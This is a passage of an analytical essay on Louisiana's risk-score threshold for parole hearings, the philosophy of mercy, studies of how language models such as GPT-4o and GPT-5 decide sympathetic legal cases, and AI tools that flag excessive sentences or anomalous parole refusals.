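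In 2021 the board had paroled Alonzo Allen, who had the same rating and a similar record. He was serving 40 years for drug and gun crimes, had twice lost his parole, and had disciplinary reports for contraband that included a pencil sharpener and two dollars' worth of sugar. His warden told the board that Allen had worked hard to overcome his addictions and had kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. A board member asked him, "Is it possible that this instrument might be wrong?" Allen said yes, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was sober, was driving a truck full time, and had not broken his parole conditions.

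Allen's success doesn't prove that his rating was wrong. If 40 of every 100 people with a given score reoffend, 60 do not, and Allen may have been one of the 60. The score doesn't distinguish them from the other 40, but the board can try to at a hearing. Even if the board released people from this group at random, on average three would stay out of trouble for every two who reoffended.

TIGER has helped other prisoners. Theortric "Bojack" Givens left Angola, the state penitentiary, after 44 years and now runs a woodworking business. LSU attributes his release partly to his low rating and partly to its law students' work. Nordyke had also calculated a score for Andrew Hundley, who received a life sentence for a murder at 15 and won parole in 2016 after 19 years. According to Nordyke, no one in the 15 years of release records who had been convicted of second-degree murder had returned to prison.

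Hundley's rating would still get him a hearing today, but Alexander's would not. As in New York, choosing by risk alone can favour the person who committed the worse crime. A board could weigh the difference in seriousness and show Alexander some leniency, which a threshold does not allow.

### How much of the fall is due to the score?

Parole in Louisiana collapsed after the governor, Jeff Landry, took office in January 2024. These are ProPublica's figures, with the grant rate worked out from them:

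| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| People paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Grants as a share of hearings | 48% | 26% |

The board would have paroled about 343 people in the second period if only the number of hearings had fallen, and about 462 if only the grant rate had fallen. Both changes therefore reduced the number of people paroled, and the fall in hearings had a somewhat larger effect.

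The threshold can explain the fall in hearings, but not why the grant rate nearly halved. On its own, it should have raised the grant rate, because it removed the applicants a cautious board would be most likely to refuse.

The unanimous vote requirement is part of the reason. Suppose each of three members would independently vote yes in 60 percent of cases. Requiring two votes would lead to parole in 65 percent of cases, and requiring all three in only 22 percent. Real members agree more often than they would if they voted independently, and the old law also required unanimity for many people, so the true effect is smaller.

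The board's members also changed. According to the Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole's *2023 Annual Report* (2024), the board included two former judges who had both been public defenders. Landry appointed five of the current seven members, including Steve Prator, a former sheriff, and Carolyn Stapleton, who had worked in victim services for a sheriff's office. Those two have voted for parole in about 21 percent of their cases, while the chair, who served under the previous governor, has done so nearly twice as often. Because a panel's vote must be unanimous, one member can block parole.

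In July 2025, Tyrone Charles, 53, apologised to his victim and told a three-member parole panel how he had changed. He was in prison for an armed robbery he was arrested for at 20. A friend who runs a charity for former prisoners promised him whatever he needed, including housing and work. Prator, a panel member whose detectives had investigated the robbery when he was the local police chief, cast the only vote against parole.

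Two defence lawyers, speaking on condition of anonymity, said they used to tell the board about a client's college degree or repaired relationship with his children, but now spend hearings limiting the damage done by the police report and the victim's opposition. Board members, rather than the score, are mostly responsible for pushing rehabilitation aside in these hearings.

Other factors also reduced the number of hearings. The longer clean-conduct rule excluded some people. The board also says that a 2017 reform made many more people eligible, and that the number left to consider shrank as they went home. Verite News (2023) reported that paroles fell by 59 percent between 2019 and 2022, but the "before" figures in the table come from 2022 and 2023, after most of that decline. The board wrote in its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) that hearings had levelled off, and that they fell in 2024 because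 new members needed training. It also points out that the share of prisoners convicted of violence rose from about 43 percent in 2012 to more than 55 percent in 2025, but that is about one percentage point a year, too slow to explain a collapse within two years.

The timing also suggests that the threshold was not the main cause of the fall in paroles. The board granted 32 paroles a month in 2023, but only 71 in all of 2024. Corrections department figures show about six a month from August 2024, when the law took effect, so about 40 of the 71 probably came earlier. Because the new members began hearing cases only on 20 March, that works out to roughly nine a month before the threshold. In 2025, with the threshold in force all year, the board granted 114, or between nine and ten a month. Most of the fall therefore seems to have happened before August 2024. This is tentative, because the figures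 come from two sets of records and because LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *LA SB5* (2024), gives the law's effective date as 29 April.

Officials cancelled at least 70 hearings because of a score between 1 August and 13 December 2024, which is a more direct measure of the threshold's effect. At that pace, the threshold would remove about 190 hearings a year, out of a total fall of about 500. Restoring them would free about 55 more people a year at the board's 2025 grant rate, or about 90 at the old rate. Annual paroles have fallen by about 315. The real effect could be larger, because the count leaves out people whose hearings officials never scheduled, or smaller, if the board refused people with higher ratings more often than others.

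### The case for the threshold

The bill's author, Senator Patrick McMath, told a committee that the board was getting so many hopeless applications that the most deserving prisoners had to wait. But the number of cases the board heard had fallen by 40 percent between 2016 and 2023. A backlog would be a reason to hear low-risk people first, but the board could do that without barring anyone else.

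Landry gave broader reasons, calling the "revolving door" of early release an insult to victims and blaming lenient sentences for violent crime. But people the board paroled reoffended much less than those who served their full terms, probably in part because the board chose people less likely to reoffend.

A stronger argument for the threshold is that boards often judge risk badly, as New York's did, and a validated score would stop them from releasing dangerous people who interview well. By that reasoning, a low score should also normally lead to release, as it does in Hawaii. In Louisiana, a low score only qualifies someone for a hearing. The board refused parole to 277 of the 391 people it heard in 2025, presumably almost all of whom had low ratings.

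The threshold also does less for public safety than it seems to, because many people with moderate or high ratings leave prison early anyway, with time off for good behaviour under Louisiana law. In 2024 the state was supervising an average of 15,732 people released for good behaviour and 2,416 released by the board. The law took the interview away from the people a board might most want to question. The board has since begun reviewing their files before release to decide whether to add conditions of supervision, but it cannot keep them in prison.

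The rule may also give prisoners less reason to behave well. Alexander wrote that people around him had lost hope and turned to drugs and violence. This is one man's account, but it fits what Kuziemko found among Georgia prisoners who lost the chance of parole.

### Punishment after the fact

The U.S. Constitution forbids laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that Louisiana's threshold seems to do this, because the chance of parole has traditionally counted as part of the sentence and prisoners can do nothing to lower their scores. Even specialists did not expect the change to affect people who were already eligible for parole. The Louisiana Parole Project, which Hundley runs, told its supporters in *Our Perspective on Louisiana's 2024 Crime Special Session* (2024) that these people would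 remain eligible.

Courts apply a test from the Supreme Court's *Garner v. Jones* (2000). The Fifth Circuit (2012), the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana, restated the test, under which a new parole rule is unlawful for earlier crimes if it creates "a sufficient risk of increasing the measure of punishment". The prisoner need not show that he would certainly have won parole under the old rule.

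Earlier court rulings have been mixed. Texas began requiring two thirds of its whole parole board, instead of a majority of a small panel, to approve the release of certain prisoners. The Fifth Circuit held that applying the new rule to a man convicted in 1975 might be unconstitutional, according to Clarke's *Change in Texas Parole Law May Be Ex Post Facto Violation*. In Washington, D.C., four prisoners won a similar case over stricter parole guidelines in 2008, according to the D.C. Circuit (2015).

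Louisiana's best precedent is a 2013 ruling that Clarke describes in *Fifth Circuit Holds Louisiana Commutation Changes Not Ex Post Facto*. Robert Howard, who had been serving life since 1968, unsuccessfully challenged new rules that let the state's pardon board refuse him a commutation hearing and made him wait longer to reapply. Like Alexander, he lost a hearing. But Howard was asking for clemency, which nobody has a right to, and the board could still choose to hear him, whereas Alexander was already eligible for parole and now nobody is allowed to hear his case.

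The hard part for a prisoner like Alexander would be proving that the old rules gave him a real chance. Allen's release helps, as does a statement by Tony Marabella, a former judge who sat on the board until 2024, that he would not turn someone down just for being a moderate risk. But some members refused to parole anyone rated above low risk even before the law required it. Figures on how often the old board released people rated moderate and high risk would largely settle the question. No court appears to have ruled on the threshold itself.

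The legislature has kept the threshold, and in 2025 it extended the 36-month clean-conduct rule to several other kinds of parole, including those for older prisoners and for people sentenced as juveniles. In 2026 it made release slightly easier by giving prisoners time off their sentences for earning an associate's degree, a two-year college qualification, as Maya Bell (2026) reports in *New Louisiana law allows incarcerated people to get time off*. This doesn't help Alexander, who can't read or write. The state's corrections budget for 2027 has reached $816.8 million, according to Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara (2026) in *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*.

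### Federal credits and immigration detention

The First Step Act also uses a threshold to limit who can use time credits, but it provides a way round it. In *Charles Gatson v. Warden Carter* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland explains that someone rated medium or high risk cannot use credits to shorten a sentence but can ask the warden to let him use them towards an earlier transfer out of prison, for example to a halfway house. The warden may approve this if the prisoner would not be a danger to society, has made a good-faith effort to lower his risk through programmes, and is unlikely to reoffend.

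Owen, the hypothetical prisoner who did six years of courses and still scored high, could easily show the effort. The other two conditions would be much harder to meet, because most men at the high level are rearrested or returned to custody. His warden would have to conclude that he is an exception, sign a document saying so, and take the blame if Owen then hurt someone. There seems to be no public count of successful petitions, so it is unclear whether this safeguard works in practice. Even so, Owen has someone he can ask, an option Alexander does not have.

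An agency can tighten a threshold without changing any law. In 2017, U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement altered its detention program, the Risk Classification Assessment, so that the program no longer recommended release. Officers could still release people without its recommendation, but Hausman found that the release rate dropped sharply.

Louisiana's threshold could also change without a vote in the legislature. The statute requires a low rating from a validated tool that the corrections secretary has approved, but it doesn't name TIGER or define "low". If the secretary approved a different tool, or the department moved the line between low and moderate, people could gain or lose the right to a hearing.

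## Can a machine be merciful?

Louisiana's threshold allows no exception for Calvin Alexander, the nearly blind prisoner whose moderate rating cost him his hearing. But a computer program doesn't have to apply a fixed threshold. Some programs learn from thousands of past decisions, and the newest can read a prisoner's whole file and write an opinion about it. Whether such a program could be merciful depends partly on what mercy is. *Apology, Legislation, and Mercy* (Weisberg, 2004) finds legal scholars divided over whether mercy fits with justice, follows from it or undermines it.

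### What mercy is

The Roman philosopher Seneca wrote *On Mercy* for the young emperor Nero, who could kill or spare almost anyone. He described mercy as a powerful person's restraint in punishing, and distinguished it from pity, which he thought a weakness because people who feel it respond to suffering without considering its cause. He thought a merciful judge decides freely, by what is fair and good instead of by a legal formula. A points table is a formula, so Seneca would not have called it merciful, however light a punishment it set.

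The philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed this idea in her 1993 essay "Equity and Mercy". Laws describe crimes in general terms, so they will be too harsh for some of the people they cover. A judge should therefore study each person and the circumstances that shaped him, much as a reader follows a character in a novel. Nussbaum thinks this usually leads to milder punishment, because someone who learns how a crime came about finds it harder to see the criminal as simply wicked. Gray (2024) lists her among those who think criminal justice needs mercy because officials often apply rules rigidly and overlook the suffering they cause.

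The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy posed a dilemma in "Mercy and Legal Justice" (1986). If a judge reduces a sentence because the person is less to blame than others, she is giving him what he deserves, which is ordinary justice. If she goes below what he deserves, she is failing at her job of imposing just punishments. A lender may forgive a debt because the money is his, but a criminal doesn't owe his punishment to the judge personally, so she can't forgive it in the same way.

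The law professor Dan Markel added an objection about equality in "Against Mercy" (2004). *Mercy in Context* discusses an example of the problem. A woman has committed a premeditated murder, for which the law requires 50 years in prison. She once won a medal for bravery in the army, which has no bearing on her guilt and which the sentencing rules ignore. If the judge shortens her sentence because of the medal, an equally guilty murderer who never joined the army will serve longer.

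Hessick (2026) disputes this argument about equal treatment. She and a colleague have proposed that judges reduce a sentence whenever any theory of punishment would count a fact in the defendant's favour. Markel did not oppose leniency itself. Markel (2005) defended the Illinois governor who had emptied the state's death row two years earlier, but argued that justice required the commutations.

Rachel Barkow, also a law professor, argued in 2008 that the growth of government agencies helps explain why mercy has declined in the United States. Lawyers came to expect officials to follow published rules, give reasons and answer to the courts. A governor can commute a sentence, and a jury can acquit someone it knows is guilty, without doing any of these things, so powers once seen as safeguards began to look lawless. Bureaucracy can't be the whole explanation, because Western European countries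 are also bureaucratic but punish less harshly. *Showing Mercy Through a Presumption of Retribution* cites the legal scholar James Whitman, who attributes the difference to a European "presumption of mercy" that protects people after conviction.

### Correction and gift

Officials can reduce a punishment because it is too harsh for a particular person, or they can spare someone a punishment that he fully deserves. Nobody has a right to this second kind of mercy. Victor, the hypothetical murderer who is dying and shows no remorse, could receive either kind. One official might release him because a year in prison is far harder on a dying man than on a healthy one. Another might think he deserves his full sentence but release him anyway because she doesn't want anyone to die in prison.

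Netanel Dagan and Shmuel Baron call the two kinds "justice mercy" and "pure mercy" in *The Compassionate Computer* (2023), and they match each with a type of algorithm. A deductive algorithm applies rules that people have written. It can handle justice mercy if officials can include the reason for mercy in a calculation of proportionate punishment. Suppose a legislature decides that prison is twice as hard for someone who is terminally ill, so a program counts each month served while terminally ill as two. A man serving six years who becomes terminally ill after four would leave prison after five.

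Officials already write leniency into rules. According to *When Mercy Discriminates*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, the grounds for federal compassionate release include illness, old age, family emergencies, abuse in custody and an unusually long sentence. In a Chinese example, *ChJGBench* (2026) tests how well AI systems write court judgments, including whether the judgments recognise grounds for leniency such as surrender, remorse, compensation and the victim's forgiveness.

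A program can apply lists like these, but Nussbaum's argument suggests that no list will be complete. Legislators who heard about the soldier's medal could add bravery to the list, but the next prisoner might have raised her brother's orphaned children. Murphy's reasoning also implies that leniency that follows from such a list is only a more detailed form of justice.

Pure mercy is harder to write down because it is unpredictable and departs from what justice requires. Dagan and Baron argue that an algorithm could include it mainly by induction. The program would learn from cases in which officials had been merciful and look for similar ones.

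### Copying past mercy

A hypothetical governor's office trains a program on 2,000 old applications for commutation. Officials granted 10 percent of the applications from people with lawyers and 2 percent of the rest. The program isn't given anyone's race, and having a lawyer is the only fact that helps it predict a grant. The governor then has the program choose the same number of people from an identical group.

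| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| With a lawyer | 600 | 300 |
| Without a lawyer | 400 | 700 |
| Granted by officials | 68 | 44 |
| Chosen by the program | 75 | 37 |

The program ranks everyone with a lawyer above everyone without one, so all 112 of its choices have lawyers. The racial gap grows even though the program has learned the officials' pattern perfectly. Officials had helped 22 people without lawyers, presumably because something unusual in each case moved them, and the program drops all 22. Pure mercy often consists of such unlikely cases, and choosing only the most likely ones removes them. A lottery that gave people with lawyers a 10 percent chance and others a 2 percent chance would preserve the pattern, but it would choose people by chance, not out of concern for them.

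A program that read the full applications might identify what moved the officials. But it could learn only from the files, and clemency officials often give no reasons, as David Dumschat found in Connecticut.

A program that perfectly copied merciful decisions might still not be merciful, because mercy depends on motive. By the reasoning of *When Mercy Discriminates*, an official who shortens a sentence to save public money isn't being merciful, even if the prisoner thinks so. Likewise, a program that chooses people for release without feeling anything for them is lenient rather than merciful.

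A machine could still carry out someone else's mercy. Legislators who vote to free dying prisoners may act from compassion, and the clerk who processes the release needn't feel anything. A program that applied their rule would be like the clerk. It is harder to say that a program is carrying out someone's mercy when it follows a pattern it found by itself, because no one may have intended that pattern. However, if a program suggests a case and the governor grants a commutation because the prisoner's story moves her, her decision is as merciful as if she had found the file on her own.

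### Who has received mercy

In practice, clemency has often favoured white people. *When Mercy Discriminates* cites a study of 39 states in which non-white applicants were far less likely to succeed. All but 13 of the 189 people George W. Bush pardoned were white, including all 34 with drug convictions. Black people made up 38 percent of federal prisoners during Donald Trump's first term but 18 percent of those who received clemency. As governor of Mississippi, Haley Barbour granted clemency to 221 people, 64 percent of whom were white, although white people made up about a third of the state's prisoners.

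The figures for Trump and Barbour compare recipients with prisoners, not with applicants, so they can't show how much of the gap is due to bias in the decisions and how much to who applied. A RAND Corporation study of federal pardons from 2001 to 2012 found that several factors linked to race might explain the difference in grant rates, including steady work, charitable activities, a lawyer's help and a probation officer's support. A program could learn to favour all of these without knowing anyone's race.

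Death row commutations follow a different pattern. Studies of cases after 1972, when the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the death penalty laws then in force, have not found that white prisoners were more likely to get a commutation. One found that the odds were about twice as high for prisoners who were not white. This may be because earlier bias sends Black defendants to death row for less serious murders, which makes them better candidates for clemency. A program trained on these cases might learn to correct for that bias without being designed to, or it might learn only that race was linked to commutation.

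Someone who shares Markel's concern about equality could conclude that officials should have less freedom to be lenient. *When Mercy Discriminates* argues that the United States tried this with mandatory minimum sentences, which moved much of the choice from judges to prosecutors. Under these laws, the odds of facing a charge with a mandatory minimum were about 1.75 times as high for Black defendants as for comparable white defendants.

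Choosing different criteria worked better. Barack Obama's clemency initiative focused on people who had served at least ten years and would have received a shorter sentence under current law. Many recipients had crack cocaine convictions, and 71 percent of all recipients were Black. In federal compassionate release, which also uses broad categories, grant rates differed by only 2.2 percentage points between racial groups. A program trained on Bush's pardons would learn a very different standard for mercy from one trained on Obama's commutations, and a person would have to decide which to use.

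### Must the judge be able to stand in the dock?

Some scholars think even a program that made excellent decisions should not judge people. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that people who judge others should be subject to the same kind of judgment themselves. Their main example is the jury. A juror who convicts someone today could be on trial next year, and knowing this should make her think "there but for the grace of God". They write that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that being able to trade places makes mercy easier, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

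Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that trading places matters because of the good it does, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. For example, if the aim is to stop judges from being careless with other people's freedom, appeals and audits might serve that purpose for a program.

Another difficulty is that human boards barely meet the ideal. A governor could in theory go to prison, but one who has never been poor or in trouble with the police may find that hard to imagine. In Horowitz's study of clemency boards, former wardens and guards seemed more open to mercy than former prosecutors. They were presumably no more likely to end up in prison, so knowing prisoners may matter more than being able to become one. People may also find it easier to imagine themselves in the place of someone similar, which could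 add to the racial gap.

Defenders of the ideal can answer that these are reasons to appoint more varied boards. They can also say that their argument concerns who has the right to judge, so it would hold even if a program made better decisions. This argument seems most persuasive for mercy as a gift, where the decision rests on one person's concern for another. It is weaker for a rule about terminal illness, which a program can apply correctly without imagining what it is like to be ill.

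### Language models as judges

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can at least respond to a sympathetic story. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested whether such stories affected the decisions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It repeated an experiment in which Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 31 American federal judges a fictional appeal based on a real war crimes case.

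A general had supplied an army that murdered civilians, and the question was whether he was guilty if he had not directed his help specifically at its crimes. Some judges received a precedent that supported his conviction, and others received one that went against it. In one version the general regretted the war and joined a reconciliation commission. In the other he mocked the court and showed no remorse. Spamann and Klöhn later gave the case to 91 law students, and Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. These are the percentages that upheld the conviction, worked out from the published differences between the groups:

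| Precedent and defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports conviction, sympathetic | 40 | 91 | 100 |
| Supports conviction, unsympathetic | 100 | 92 | 96 |
| Against conviction, sympathetic | 83 | 60 | 80 |
| Against conviction, unsympathetic | 88 | 61 | 72 |

The judges upheld the unsympathetic general's conviction in 14 of 15 decisions and the sympathetic general's in 9 of 16. GPT-4o, like the students, mostly followed the precedent and ignored the general's character. The evidence about the judges is weak, because only six to ten of them decided each version. They were also more likely to uphold the sympathetic general's conviction when the precedent favored overturning it, which makes little sense.

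Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it to consider sympathy, it acknowledged the general's work for reconciliation but gave it no weight. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges rely on more than formal rules, it also upheld the sympathetic general's conviction. The defendant's character made a clear difference only when GPT-4o played a legal scholar reviewing the trial. Posner and Saran call this more human, but they also report that the model agreed more often with the sympathetic general's conviction, the opposite of what the judges did.

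The journal version, Posner and Saran (2026), adds newer models. Eight of its tests used models that could read all the documents in full. Sympathy helped the general in three of these tests, hurt him in one and made no difference in four, including both tests of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the sympathetic details because it worked from summaries. But they also report that those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

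In a follow-up study, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a more ordinary case that 61 federal judges had already decided. A woman badly hurt in a car accident was due $750,000 for pain and other nonfinancial harms. Kansas law would limit her to $250,000, while Nebraska law had no limit. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state's law in all 200 runs, and the judges did so 52 percent of the time. Making the woman or the driver more sympathetic did not noticeably affect the choices of GPT-5 or the judges.

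The judges seemed to care about the result. The law required the limit in 46 percent of their cases, but they applied it in 31 percent, perhaps because they thought it unjust to deny a seriously injured woman full compensation. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro always applied it when the law required it, while two of Meta's Llama 4 models tended to avoid it, as the judges did. Some of the judges' apparent errors may not have been errors, because one of the two legal tests in the experiment left room for judgement.

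In both experiments, the defendant's or the parties' character was not supposed to affect the answer, so a model that ignored it was following instructions. Clemency officials, however, may lawfully let a prisoner's story influence them. These results show that several models follow rules more closely than judges do, but not that the models would refuse mercy where the rules allow it.

Posner's explanation for the models' behaviour is a problem for programs that learn from past mercy. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he told an audience in April 2026 that models learn the "official story" of law from written opinions. Sympathy seems to have influenced the judges in the war crimes experiment, but none of them mentioned it in their reasons. A model trained on such opinions would learn the reasons officials gave instead of the ones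 that influenced them. Posner also doubts that a model's stated reasons are what produced its decision, so a compassionate opinion from a model would be poor evidence of compassion. Human explanations can mislead too. For example, Louisiana board members gave one reason in private for refusing a man and others on the record.

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) gave models more room to be lenient by letting them acquit or choose a more or less serious charge. Twenty models played jurors with various backgrounds and political views in 500 invented criminal cases, producing 432,000 decisions. Each model decided with and without a statement of about 15 sentences in which the defendant appealed for sympathy, explained what had happened or expressed remorse.

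The statement made no difference in 68 to 86 percent of decisions, depending on the model. On average it made 15 of the 20 models harsher, but the average changes across all 20 were small, ranging from 0.55 points milder for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.59 points harsher for Qwen3 on a severity scale of 0 to 15. Some simulated jurors took remorse as a sign of guilt. This is less likely to matter at a parole hearing, where the applicant's guilt is already settled and boards usually reward people for admitting it.

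Most of the models were also more lenient when the defendant's background suited the juror's politics. One simulated juror trusted a defendant "as a father and small-business owner". Wu had told the models to play jurors with these political views, so the result doesn't show that they would favour anyone without that instruction. But it suggests that a model told to imitate merciful people may also imitate their preference for people like themselves.

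Another 2026 experiment compared the sentences that GPT, Gemini, Claude and 123 retired judges gave in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that the models' sentences varied less and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own. Because nobody knows the correct sentence, the researchers used that average as a benchmark and concluded that models can be more accurate than judges.

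This is good evidence of consistency, which Markel would value, but the benchmark scores mercy as an error. If nine judges give a man ten years and a tenth gives him two, the average is 9.2 years and the tenth judge is the least accurate. She may have been careless, or she may have noticed something about him that the others missed. The average doesn't show which, and a model that always stayed close to it would never give the two-year sentence.

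## Can AI find people who deserve a second look?

AI might help officials show mercy, even if it can't be merciful itself. Many prisoners who could make a good case for release never reach an official with the power to grant it. They may have no lawyer, or not know that the law has changed in their favour. Some projects now use AI to look for these prisoners, or to check decisions by officials who denied release. There is still little evidence of how many prisoners these projects have helped.

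### Searching for excessive sentences

Redo.io is a free online database of individual prison sentences in California. It shows each person's demographic details, earlier convictions and sentence enhancements (extra years for facts such as using a gun). The project uses machine-learning models to look for people serving excessive terms for offences that aren't serious, and refers their cases to public defenders and prosecutors.

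After a referral, a lawyer still has to read the file, find a legal ground for a shorter sentence and persuade a judge before anyone can be freed. California offers several such grounds. Voters narrowed the state's "three strikes" law in 2012, and since 2019 prosecutors have been able to ask a court to reduce an old sentence. The state's Racial Justice Act lets defendants use statistics to argue that sentencing was biased. Redo.io offers lawyers analyses to support these arguments, such as whether Black defendants charged with carjacking in the 1990s received unusually harsh sentences.

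Much of the tool's value may come from simple searching. A law clinic that wants to find everyone serving life for a minor third offence can get a list in seconds instead of going through records one at a time. Deciding which other sentences are excessive is harder. Suppose 200 people committed the same crime and have similar records. If 190 of them got eight years and ten got 20, comparing their sentences will pick out the ten. If 190 got 20 years and ten got eight, it won't pick out anyone serving 20 years, although the sentence is just as long. Comparison can reveal unequal treatment, but a person has to decide whether everyone's sentence is too long.

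The database exists, and Redo.io works with law clinics such as Stanford's Three Strikes Project. But there seems to be no published count of how many people the models have flagged, how often lawyers agreed, or how many judges then shortened a sentence. This makes it hard to assess Redo.io's claims that its tool is accurate and doesn't worsen racial, economic or gender bias.

The search's inputs also limit whom it can find. A search like this might find someone like Calvin Alexander, who was sentenced to 20 years for drug crimes in Louisiana, if he were in California. It would not find Victor, the hypothetical dying murderer, because murder is a serious offence and sentencing records don't cover his health.

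### Checking the board's refusals

A program can also examine the people who make the decisions. In *The Recon Approach*, Bell, Hong and colleagues (2021) propose doing this for California's parole hearings. Kristen Bell, the law professor who studied the hearings of people who committed their crimes before age 18, worked with computer scientists at Stanford. The team collected 35,105 hearing transcripts from 2007 to 2018.

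The first part of their method, "reconnaissance", uses language software to extract perhaps 50 facts from each transcript, such as the conviction, the time served, the courses completed and the decision. Statistical models then show which facts are associated with a grant of parole. Earlier researchers did much the same for a few hundred hearings at a time, but software could cover every hearing and keep the results up to date.

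The second part, "reconsideration", looks for individual decisions that don't fit the usual pattern. One way is to compare a refusal with the most similar cases, known as its nearest neighbours. If 18 of the 20 most similar applicants won parole, the program flags the refusal. A review unit, an auditor or a lawyer then reads the case and decides whether to ask the board to reconsider. The program doesn't predict what the prisoner will do, and it plays no part in the original decision.

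California particularly needs a public list of odd refusals, which would expose some of the mistakes that now go unnoticed. Bell and colleagues report that the governor's office reviews every grant of parole but only a small fraction of refusals. Of 6,061 hearings scheduled in 2019, 1,184 ended in a grant.

The difficulty is that the board's usual practice becomes the standard for judging its decisions. Suppose 50 applicants have equally good records and differ only in their lawyers:

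| | Paroled | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Private lawyer | 36 | 4 |
| Appointed lawyer | 2 | 8 |

If the program ignores the type of lawyer, it compares a man who had an appointed lawyer and was refused parole with all 50 applicants. Because 76 percent of them won parole, the decision looks odd. If the program counts the type of lawyer as a relevant similarity, it compares him with others who had appointed lawyers, and the decision looks normal. The same choice arises with race or a prosecutor's opposition. Someone has to decide which facts should matter before the program can identify similar cases. Bell and colleagues call the risk of perpetuating existing inequities the most fundamental challenge to their approach.

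The method may also work least well where decisions are most erratic. In Bell's earlier data, the board's decisions on people in the middle of her rehabilitation index were split almost evenly, so no single refusal there would look like an exception. Better information about each case might separate these people into clearer groups, or it might confirm that the board's decisions about them were close to random.

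*The Recon Approach* describes a proposal and some early work on it. Extracting the facts is hard because a hearing is a long conversation. A commissioner may mention a disciplinary report from 2009, for example, and the prisoner may correct the date an hour later. Even with a perfect tool, officials would decide the remedy. Bell and colleagues point out that one board might use the tool to reverse thousands of refusals and another only a handful, and that both could boast of using the latest technology.

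The project was modeled on the work of David Baldus and other researchers, who collected information by hand from thousands of records in death penalty cases and found that a death sentence was more likely if the victim was white. The effect of that work depended heavily on how courts and lawmakers responded. In 1987 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the pattern did not establish a constitutional violation, but the research still led to decades of lawsuits and to new laws in some states.

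### Reading clemency files

The Open Source AI Foundation's 20% Project aims to speed up clemency using agentic AI, meaning a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The program would read the documents in a case and make a recommendation to the officials handling it. The project is named for the United States' share of the world's prisoners, roughly 20 percent, compared with 5 percent of the world's population. The project's president, Michael "Harry-O" Harris, founded Death Row Records and spent 33 years in prison before receiving presidential clemency.

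So far these are only plans. The Hayride's *AI*, an article on a Louisiana political website, describes the launch but gives no results. It cites Laqueur and Copus's study of New York's parole board as an example of agentic AI, but the study used an ordinary statistical model, so it isn't evidence that an AI agent can read a clemency file well.

The project's lawyer, Brad Cohen, argues that each application takes an enormous amount of time. A program could help applicants without lawyers assemble their documents, and help an office that wants to grant more commutations find good cases. But faster reading helps only if reading time is the main obstacle. It would have done little for federal applicants in 2025, when President Trump mostly bypassed the Justice Department's process.

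Harris says that officials refused to release him several times because of "emotional bias", and he expects AI to avoid this. Fear of a public backlash does lead officials to refuse people who would be safe to release. But emotion can also lead an official to free someone, and a program that excluded emotion entirely might be no better for people like Victor, whose best argument is an appeal to compassion.

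### Release dates and security levels

In England and Wales, the government has turned to AI for the more basic task of releasing the right person on the right day. Ministers announced extra checks and AI tools in autumn 2025 after mistaken releases rose. By April 2026, recorded mistakes had fallen by 32 percent compared with the same period a year earlier, according to *Digital overhaul of prison system to drive down release errors*, a government press release.

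The announcement doesn't explain what the AI tools do, so we can't tell how much of the fall is due to them. Prison staff were also checking cases more carefully, and a new helpline to the courts had dealt with more than 1,000 urgent queries since December. The government's spending plans are more specific, but AI is not prominent in them. The plans total up to £82 million, of which £20 million is for replacing the paper processes behind sentence calculations, including with "smart inboxes" that send misdirected documents to the right place. Another £4 million is for automating the calculations. Most of the rest is for better data and a single digital identity for each prisoner, which staff will check with fingerprints and facial scans.

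The Sentencing Act 2026 sets the fraction of a sentence that each category of prisoner must serve, although a title such as The National's *UK government early prisoner release scheme boosted by AI* (2026) might suggest that AI chooses who leaves. Working out a release date is therefore mostly arithmetic, and the hard part is knowing which category a person belongs to. A clerk who applies a half instead of a third to a six-year sentence keeps someone in prison a year too long, and the opposite mistake frees someone a year early. The official count of mistaken releases includes only people freed too early. An automated calculation could prevent both errors, but the government would have to count people held too long to know whether it did.

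Late changes to the rules make errors more likely. The government excluded several more offences in August 2026, less than two months before the first releases. Pia Sinha, chief executive of the Prison Reform Trust, a charity, said these exclusions had disrupted the careful planning the scheme needed (quoted in Hewson, 2026, *PRT comment*). Software would have to incorporate such changes too, and a mistake in one rule would affect everyone that rule covered, as happened with the swapped formulas in the Netherlands.

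Michigan is testing software that has more influence over prisoners' lives. The state planned to begin a trial of a new system for assigning security levels, developed with the nonprofit technology organisation Recidiviz, in selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, explains that staff will use continuously updated data instead of information collected at set intervals. Officials say the system will predict violence about 30 percent more accurately, but they have not said how they calculated this. If the old method identified 50 of every 100 men who later became violent, the new one might identify 65, or the figure might instead mean 30 percent fewer mistakes of every kind.

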